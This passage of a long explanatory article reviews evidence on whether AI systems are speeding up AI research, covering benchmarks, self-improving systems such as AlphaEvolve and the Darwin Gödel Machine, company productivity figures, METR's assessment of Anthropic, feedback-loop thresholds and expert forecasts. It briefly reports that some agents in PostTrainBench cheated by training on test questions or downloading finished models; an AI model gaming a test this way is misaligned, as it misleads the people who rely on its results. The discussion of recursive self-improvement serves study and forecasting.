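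Claude has clearly become much better at this kind of work, but a company could not expect a similar gain from its real training code. A program can run 52 times as fast on the same machine only if the original used less than 2% of the machine's capacity. The chip routines in Cunningham and colleagues' example could be made at most twice as fast.

PostTrainBench, first published in early 2026, tests how well an AI system can improve another AI model, which is closer to the work that would drive an intelligence explosion. The system gets a model that has only been through pretraining, and has ten hours on a single chip to raise the model's score on a given test. In the original results, models trained by the best AI agent scored about 23% on average, compared with 51% for the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions.

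The comparison is unfair to both sides. The developers had far more time and computing power, but their models had to be useful for many purposes, while each agent only had to prepare its model for one test. This narrower aim sometimes let an agent win. One raised a small Google model's score on a test of using software tools to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a model that someone else had already finished.

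METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, has the most careful comparison between AI agents and human experts. It consists of seven machine-learning problems, such as making a program faster or predicting how a model's performance changes with size. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With two hours for each problem, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high.

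The agents of 2024 tried many quick ideas and soon stopped making progress, while people kept learning from their failures. Those models are long out of date, and METR has since used RE-Bench tasks to measure AI time horizons, which have grown greatly. RE-Bench's design is still valuable because it shows how progress depends on the time available. An AI system that beats experts over an afternoon might fall behind them over a month, and the longer comparison matters more for research that takes months.

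Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, a current model, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### Research without an answer key

Anthropic has also used Claude models as automated alignment researchers, which look for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which the models studied how to use a weaker model to train a stronger one, a small version of the problem people would face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The models worked on their own and found better solutions than human experts had.

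This is impressive, since the AI researchers had to come up with the methods as well as write the code. But progress on this problem has a natural score, which is how much of the stronger model's ability the training brings out. The AI researchers could try an idea, see the score and try again. Many problems in alignment lack such a score, because nobody knows how to measure whether a system would behave well in new situations.

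In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions from unpublished papers, so the answers could not have been in the agents' training data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves. The original researchers judged the two results and rejected both.

Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. The original researchers may have preferred their own approach, but they were also best able to spot a weak argument or a missing experiment. Their verdict fits METR's finding about evaluation design. AI systems can do much of the work of research and still produce something an expert wouldn't use.

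In an earlier test, described in a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Chris Lu and colleagues, a system produced research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. The researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent, and one passed peer review. This is less impressive than it looks, because workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conferences do. The result shows that the system could produce a plausible small paper at least some of the time, but not that the paper helped anybody else's research.

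Passing review is also a poor measure of how much a system speeds up AI progress. A human reviewer spends a few hours checking whether a paper is sound and interesting. A system could pass that check with many workshop papers and still produce no idea that improves a company's next model.

However, Chan and colleagues cite evidence that, in some situations, AI systems predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. Judging ideas may be easier than coming up with good ones. If so, AI systems could help people choose among ideas before the systems can reliably come up with good ones themselves. That could save a lot of computing power, since a company would run fewer experiments on ideas that fail.

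### When the improvement feeds back

None of these tests closes the feedback loop, because the AI system's results do not improve the system itself. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, came closer. It uses Gemini models to suggest changes to a program, scores each version with an automatic test, and bases further changes on the best versions. Google used it to speed up a routine in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%.

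These two figures imply that the routine took up about 5% of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved only that much. The improvement was useful to Google, because 1% of a large training run is worth a lot of money, but it adds little to the speed of AI research. If each of the next ten generations of Gemini saved another 1%, training would take about 10% less time. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold every year.

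DeepMind described one cycle of self-improvement. It called the gains moderate and said it would be months before they could help the next version of AlphaEvolve. To show that the gains compound, DeepMind would need evidence that training a model with the improved code makes it find larger improvements or find them faster. Shortening a training run by 1% is unlikely to make the model noticeably better at research.

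The Darwin Gödel Machine, another system from 2025, completed many more rounds. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, tests the new version on programming problems and keeps a collection of versions to build on. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. In a control experiment, its designers kept the part that did the rewriting fixed, and the agent improved less. This suggests that better versions were also better at making further improvements, which is the kind of compounding that Good's argument depends on.

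But the underlying language model stayed the same, so this is the quick, limited loop that Ord described. The agent's improvements included editing files more carefully and checking several solutions. The experiment is good evidence that self-improvement can last for dozens of rounds, but weak evidence that it could continue once the easy changes to the scaffold run out.

El Louadi (2025) went much further in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writing that no system had ever shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement" and that every experiment designed to test the idea had produced modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80-round experiment, published several months earlier, contradicts the second claim.

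The first part has held up better. A year later, no published experiment shows an AI system that keeps improving itself without people and without a fixed limit such as an unchanging language model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, AI has sped up research at Anthropic considerably, but human researchers remain in control. METR, however, saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

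El Louadi also presents a curve of AI progress from 2012 to 2025 with no sudden acceleration. But he calculated it from the growth of training compute, using a standard formula for how much extra compute improves a model. The curve would look the same even if AI systems had greatly improved the algorithms, so it can't rule this out.

His other main chart shows annual gains on MMLU, an exam for language models, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on AI rose. Gains must shrink as scores approach the exam's maximum of 100%. His claim that self-improvement had not been sustained is therefore much better supported than his conclusion that progress was already running into diminishing returns.

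The absence of an intelligence explosion by 2025 is weak evidence against a future one. If an explosion requires AI systems that can do nearly all AI research, it should not be expected before such systems exist. Its absence mostly shows that this condition had not been met, which few people dispute. The evidence would be much stronger if AI systems had taken over nearly all the research and progress had still not sped up.

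### Trials with human workers

Testing an AI system by itself doesn't measure how it affects the people who use it. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected to be 24% faster and afterwards still believed they had been about 20% faster.

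The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. In a follow-up published in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both margins of error included zero effect.

METR's follow-up required developers to do half their tasks without AI, which many no longer wanted to do. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI, so the follow-up probably underestimates the benefit. Fair comparisons get harder to run as AI gets more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

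The most lasting result of the first trial may be the developers' misjudgement. Their estimate was wrong by almost 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work themselves. Researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them could be wrong by a similar amount, in either direction.

Test scores can overstate how useful an AI system's work is, partly because finished work has to meet standards a program cannot check. METR found that AI agents score substantially lower when people assess the whole result than when automatic tests are used. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, ignore a project's conventions or break something the tests don't cover. Finding and fixing these faults can take a person longer than writing the code themselves.

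### From a test score to a faster research programme

Companies have begun to publish success rates for the work their researchers actually give to AI agents. The rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

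In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such figures that the time horizon is misleading. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had the same success rate on tasks about four hours long. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October than test-based forecasts would suggest.

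He is right about the size of the gap at the 80% horizon, but the gap is different at the 50% horizon. Both horizons in the table were calculated from OpenAI's success rates on tasks of two lengths, assumed to be three and six hours, using the same kind of curve as METR.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
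| Implied 50% horizon | About 55 minutes | About 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling roughly every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's tests. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Its values are very rough because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones it is based on, but the October value is close to Naam's. Agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

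The length of the 50% horizon is also less puzzling than Naam's comparison makes it seem. It is about a seventh of the 16 hours at which METR's tests stopped being reliable. Naam also mentions an estimate that an expert who knows a project can do METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the people METR hired. A task that takes such an expert two hours might take a newcomer up to 20 hours, or two and a half working days.

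The missing reliability is harder to dismiss. Naam's OpenAI figure already allows for real tasks that fail for reasons greater ability would not fix, such as an unclear request or a broken tool, and he says his conclusions hold under different assumptions about these failures. Reliability matters because research consists of steps that depend on one another. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at each of ten steps completes all ten only about 11% of the time, unless somebody notices the mistakes. People therefore keep checking the work long after agents can do most of the individual steps. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that apparently finished work can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct.

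According to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, the success rate understates how much the agents improved. In the same report, OpenAI researchers who work on safety and post-training credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's newest models, while one pretraining researcher said that an agent had suggested important ones.

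Even a reliable agent would speed up a research programme only to the extent that the work it takes over was slowing the programme down. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the past year, the company's models improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index of ability. The two figures have different baselines, since Anthropic's researchers were already using AI a year ago, and the 12 is the same kind of self-estimate that developers got wrong in METR's trial. But if the staff are even roughly right, most of their extra output has not led to faster progress.

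## Records from inside the AI companies

AI companies publish much more about the share of their research that AI does than about how much AI speeds it up. The figures on speed matter more because the intelligence explosion hypothesis is about the pace of research, but the companies keep most of the evidence behind those figures secret.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its approved code that AI systems wrote. According to Chan and colleagues, this share rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The figure measures only the amount of code, so a routine test counts as much as a new training method.

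Anthropic also rates how much responsibility Claude takes for each piece of AI research. The share that Claude "leads" rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues describe leading as completing work with only high-level human supervision. But Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that Anthropic's chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks and completing none autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the share could rise without any change in the research if newer models judge AI's contribution more generously than older ones did.

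In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's success rates suggest that the intern needs a lot of supervision. Naam notes that agents finished only 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes without help. In October, they still needed help or failed on nearly two-thirds of tasks of four to eight hours.

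Cunningham and colleagues also quote a July 2026 figure from OpenAI, which shows that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so its decision to run agents on them is better evidence that the agents are valuable than a survey would be. The figure doesn't show how much research the company got from the agents.

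Google has been less specific. The blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on an October earnings call that AI was already speeding up the training and release of models, though executives have good reasons to sound optimistic on such calls.

### Why automation is not acceleration

Two companies where AI writes 80% of the code can progress at very different rates. If people write as much code as before and AI adds four times that amount, the company produces five times as much code. If people write a fifth as much as before and AI makes up the difference, AI's share is still 80%, but the company produces no more than it used to.

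Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) argues that this implies a large gain in research too, because in all the economic models he considers, coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. For example, if each 1% increase in code raises research output by a third of 1%, eight times as much code doubles research output.

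This inference assumes that each line is as good and concise as before. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output in the example rises about 1.6 times. Kwa warns that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no human reviewer did.

Even a large productivity gain for individual researchers produces a smaller gain in overall AI progress. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of researchers' work, research also needs compute for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data instead of better algorithms.

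Suppose, for illustration, that the faster engineering makes all research labour 1.4 times as productive. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithms improve about 1.18 times as fast (the square root of 1.4). If algorithms account for 70% of progress, overall progress is only about 1.13 times as fast.

Progress can also speed up without full automation. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument did not account for this possibility. METR also thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

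### Are the models improving faster?

The most direct test measures the models themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, so researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and the end of 2025, almost twice as fast as before. In September 2026, it estimated that the rise since September 2024 had been 14 points a year. The clearest acceleration therefore came in 2024, before AI agents did much research, and the trend across the industry has been steady since.

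The timing of releases can distort such trends. A company that releases small improvements every month may seem to progress faster than one that saves them for a yearly model. Epoch AI therefore draws straight lines between record-setting models in one version of its test for acceleration, but this still leaves out models that companies haven't released.

Progress can also get faster because companies spend more on it. The economics blog Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. That would be a sign of diminishing returns.

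In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

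The difference matters because Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed it, though METR agreed that they posed a low catastrophic risk. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall.

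METR published its own estimate on 5 November, after spending eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

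Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

The figure also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

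METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That is less than a doubling, so Anthropic's public statement in August may have been literally true, but METR's margin of error is too wide to be sure.

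### Where the 15% threshold comes from

A doubling of the pace could still be a one-off gain. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether each improvement in AI produces enough extra research to pay for the next improvement. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Among past models, doubling the training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch index. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
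2. Efficiency and research effort have both recently tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1. To keep efficiency growing at the same rate, a company must therefore double its research effort each time efficiency doubles.
3. For AI to supply all that extra effort, a gain of 4.5 points has to double research productivity. Compounded continuously, this is about 15% for each point.

The estimate of the real figure starts in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later said they were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by about half, and the company would have to make up the rest by hiring people and buying chips.

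Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is very rough and think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The two parts of the ratio also come from different models, since the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

The threshold depends on r. If r were 0.5, each point would have to raise productivity by 31%. If r were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, about 8% would be enough, and the loop would already sustain itself at 9%. The conclusion that AI research is still below the threshold therefore depends on r, which nobody knows well.

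Cunningham and colleagues also expect the return on each point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

Anthropic's latest staff polls seem to support this. According to The Indian Express, staff reported a twelvefold gain in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, that doubling would meet the threshold if the newer model is less than 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. But Infobae reports that METR considers these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is different from the gain for the whole company.

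### Why Naam finds the loop much weaker

At 9% a point, the loop would need to become about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself, though Naam thinks it would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong. He expects rapid progress and even superhuman AI in fields where a computer can check the answers, but doubts that today's methods lead to runaway improvement in everything.

His reasons, as Noahpinion summarises them, are that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability brings a smaller speed-up, and that faster progress would require exponentially more compute and money. In September, he also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

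Much of the gap between the two estimates can come from one assumption about how much of a researcher's personal gain carries over to research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues count the fourfold gain in full, although they say the true effect on research is probably smaller because labour is only one input. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour contributes a third of research, a fourfold personal gain multiplies research output by only about 1.6 (the cube root of four).

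The table puts several assumptions into Cunningham and colleagues' equation, keeping r at 1 and spreading each gain over the same 16 points.

| Assumed gain from AI | Gain in research per point | How many times as strong the loop must become |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold personal gain, counted in full | 9% | 1.8 |
| 2.2-fold gain in software research, based on METR's estimate | 5% | 3.1 |
| Fourfold personal gain, labour a third of research | 2.9% | 5.3 |
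| Twofold personal gain, labour a third of research | 1.5% | 10.7 |

The last two rows come close to Naam's range. The twofold gain is the top of the 1.4- to 2-fold range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. Naam may have reached his figure another way, since a lower r would have the same effect. But the rows show that he could largely agree with Cunningham and colleagues about the loop and still publish a very different number. Their 9% is best read as an upper limit on the past return if r is 1.

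The row based on METR's estimate is calculated from the 1.6-fold effect on overall progress, assuming that half of progress comes from software and that all of the speed-up happened there. It has the advantage of not relying on the staff's opinions about their own productivity. METR's report is strong evidence against Naam's claim that progress had not accelerated, but the row shows that the report is also compatible with a loop that is still well below the threshold.

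But all four rows are averages, so if most of the benefit came with the last few points, the loop is stronger now than any row indicates.

### Faster at some things, slower at others

A loop could also pass the threshold without making AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into AI research, so AI systems could keep getting better at speeding up training programs while hardly improving at running a hospital.

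The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate has an extra term, which measures how their response to better algorithms changes over time. Suppose the loops through narrow capabilities have a total strength of 1.2, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. If every 1% gain in efficiency makes broad capabilities 0.3% less responsive to further gains, their total is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, and they would keep improving without accelerating.

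This could happen if better training alone let AI surpass people at optimising algorithms, while other fields still lacked the data AI needs to learn them. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the extra term is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch index have risen by nearly the same amount with each doubling of compute. This is weak evidence about abilities that benchmarks don't measure. METR's estimate has the same limit, since it covers only well-specified tasks.

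The same problem can arise within AI research, because the steps that AI can't improve will soon limit the gain from the ones it can. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", with fast progress on algorithms that need few resources to test, such as those for running finished models, and slower progress on models' basic design.

Narrow progress might also become broad. An AI system tasked with raising a benchmark score could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field. The economy shows little sign of this so far. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Slow adoption could explain this just as well as narrow abilities could.

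### What outsiders would need to know

No company can observe how fast its research would have gone without AI, so every claim about acceleration relies partly on a guess about that speed, which outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report is still much more credible than a company's own account, because METR took no payment and Anthropic did not control the conclusions. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR found hard to interpret.

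Internal company records matter most for assessing bottlenecks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's finding that it saw no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its conclusion.

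Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His argument is fair for technical methods but applies much less to totals and percentages.

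Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would most like companies to publish. Knowing how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing would help researchers estimate r, but outsiders can't measure that growth without knowing how much compute companies have used to train their recent models.

Forecasters would also like to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. If companies spend efficiently, these shares show how much each input matters. The share that goes to running AI systems as researchers is not public, and it alone could change the forecast.

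Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates which imply that one point on the index has about the same effect as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. They multiply this by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers to get the effect on research as a whole. If the share were 10%, one point would raise research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%. The threshold with r at 1 is 15%, so the loop would have to become about 5 to 10 times as strong, which is Naam's range. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. These numbers could be well off, because the estimates of a point's effect date from 2023 and combine two separate studies. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in six months suggests that the share is changing quickly.

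Finally, they ask for AI's share of technical advances. A company could list the changes that most improved its latest model and record whether a person or an AI system had the idea, tested it and decided to adopt it. This would be far more informative than AI's share of the code, because one good idea can matter more than a million lines. McCandlish, summarising METR's findings, said that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If companies published such a list for each new model, readers could see when AI starts to do so.

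## What experts and forecasters expect

AI researchers have answered survey questions about an intelligence explosion since 2016. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, asks people who have published at leading AI conferences to suppose that AI systems do nearly all research and development. Improvements in AI would then speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and in less than five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents rate how likely this argument is to be "broadly correct".

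The table compares the 2016 answers, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), with those from October 2023.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 (232 answers) | 2023 (299 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 21% | 24% |
| 40% or less | 50% | 47% |

In both rounds, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely and about half thought it unlikely. The small differences are within sampling error.

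A respondent could agree with this argument without expecting an intelligence explosion, because the wording is only that the loop "could" have this effect, and only once AI does nearly all research. But the argument also requires a tenfold acceleration of technology in general, so someone who expects AI software to advance rapidly while medicine and energy improve at their usual pace should reject it, even though they expect an intelligence explosion.

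Respondents gave lower answers when asked for a prediction instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper by Katja Grace and colleagues on the 2023 round, reports a median chance of 20% that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within those two years was 10%. Both figures were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 respondents gave a median chance of 60% that AI would be vastly better within thirty years.

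Oddly, these answers stayed the same while other forecasts changed a lot. Over the same seven years, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 to 2047. Perhaps they reasoned, correctly, that more capable AI is only weak evidence about returns to research. More probably, few had thought hard about the question. Only about 10% said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

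### Twenty-five researchers, at greater length

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself without people.

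The study's best-known result is that 20 of the 25 interviewees identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) added that all but two had said it could lead to an intelligence explosion. The study reports only that all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as a natural consequence of automated research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds.

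These results are compatible, because a risk can be severe without being likely. The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that automated research would make every other AI risk worse. That could happen with a modest speed-up and no intelligence explosion.

The figure of 20 is also uncertain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), citing the study's own chart, puts the number who called automated research a serious or primary risk at only 14 of 25. Field and colleagues had Claude sort the transcripts into categories for the charts. Field alone did the rest of the coding, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed. It is safer to say that a majority were seriously worried.

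Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it needed a conceptual breakthrough. Company staff said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that people who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Each group has a reason to lean the way it does. Companies need investors, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to work for them.

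Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found some by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. The sample therefore over-represents people who already took the subject seriously, so it is better evidence of their reasons than of how common their views are. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having or recognising good ideas, which they often expected to be harder for AI. In METR's later tests, models did worst at tasks that need judgement, which supports this expectation.

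A newer survey shows how much forecasts depend on what people take recursive self-improvement to mean. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 authors of AI papers when AI would help create better versions of itself that could continue the process with little human intervention. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% said this already existed, 21% expected it within two years, and 3% said it would never happen. The 26% have a reasonable argument if "little" intervention includes a person setting the goal and approving the result. But 6% of respondents said that superintelligence already existed, which suggests that some read the definitions very loosely.

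### Dates for the steps on the way

Forecasts of when AI will automate research range from next year to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters have different achievements in mind.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It announced this goal in October 2025, along with a goal of having an AI research intern by September 2026, which it says it met. These goals are not forecasts, since a company may choose an ambitious date to motivate its staff or impress investors. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028.

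The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts the arrival of an earlier step, which it calls the automated coder. This is an AI system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. In the project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median date was in 2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in 2030. In their model, AI systems next acquire research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and so learn more from the same computing power. The feedback loop then either accelerates or fades, depending on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In this model, a company could therefore have an automated coder for years without an explosion.

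The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the project's best-known scenario, uses a broader standard: AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance of reaching it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

The largest groups of forecasters expect later dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' fourth survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, set a demanding standard in spring 2026: AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI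 existed, and 2050 as the median date if so. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, said 2047.

| Forecaster | What AI must be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo; Lifland | Replace a company's coding staff | 2028; 2030 (medians) |
| OpenAI | Work as an automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Clark | Build its successor without people | 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 |
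| Alexander | Do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 (median) |
| AI Impacts respondents | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |

Differing definitions explain much of the spread in forecasts, but not all of it. AI could write all of a company's code in 2028 and still be a poor lawyer in 2040. But if AI systems automated their own research in 2028 and an intelligence explosion followed within a year or two, they would probably beat the best lawyers long before 2050. Clark's odds and the panel's median are therefore consistent only if automated research would lead to no such explosion, or to one that stayed narrow.

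The panel's date is a forecast of what other panellists will say. On another question, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% probability of that scenario and had to be corrected.

Kokotajlo also polled about a hundred people by show of hands, roughly 40% of them staff of leading AI companies, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). They typically expected that the first company to fully automate its research would be about three months ahead of its rivals. Few of them seem to imagine a single project far ahead of all the others, as Yudkowsky did in 2008.

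### How AI 2027 has done so far

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, 2027 begins with AI systems that do research under human direction, the first system to surpass the best human coders appears in March, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. Qubit notes that the project intends its scenarios as aids to strategy and not as prophecies, but the monthly dates make *AI 2027* one of the few such accounts that anyone can check as events unfold.

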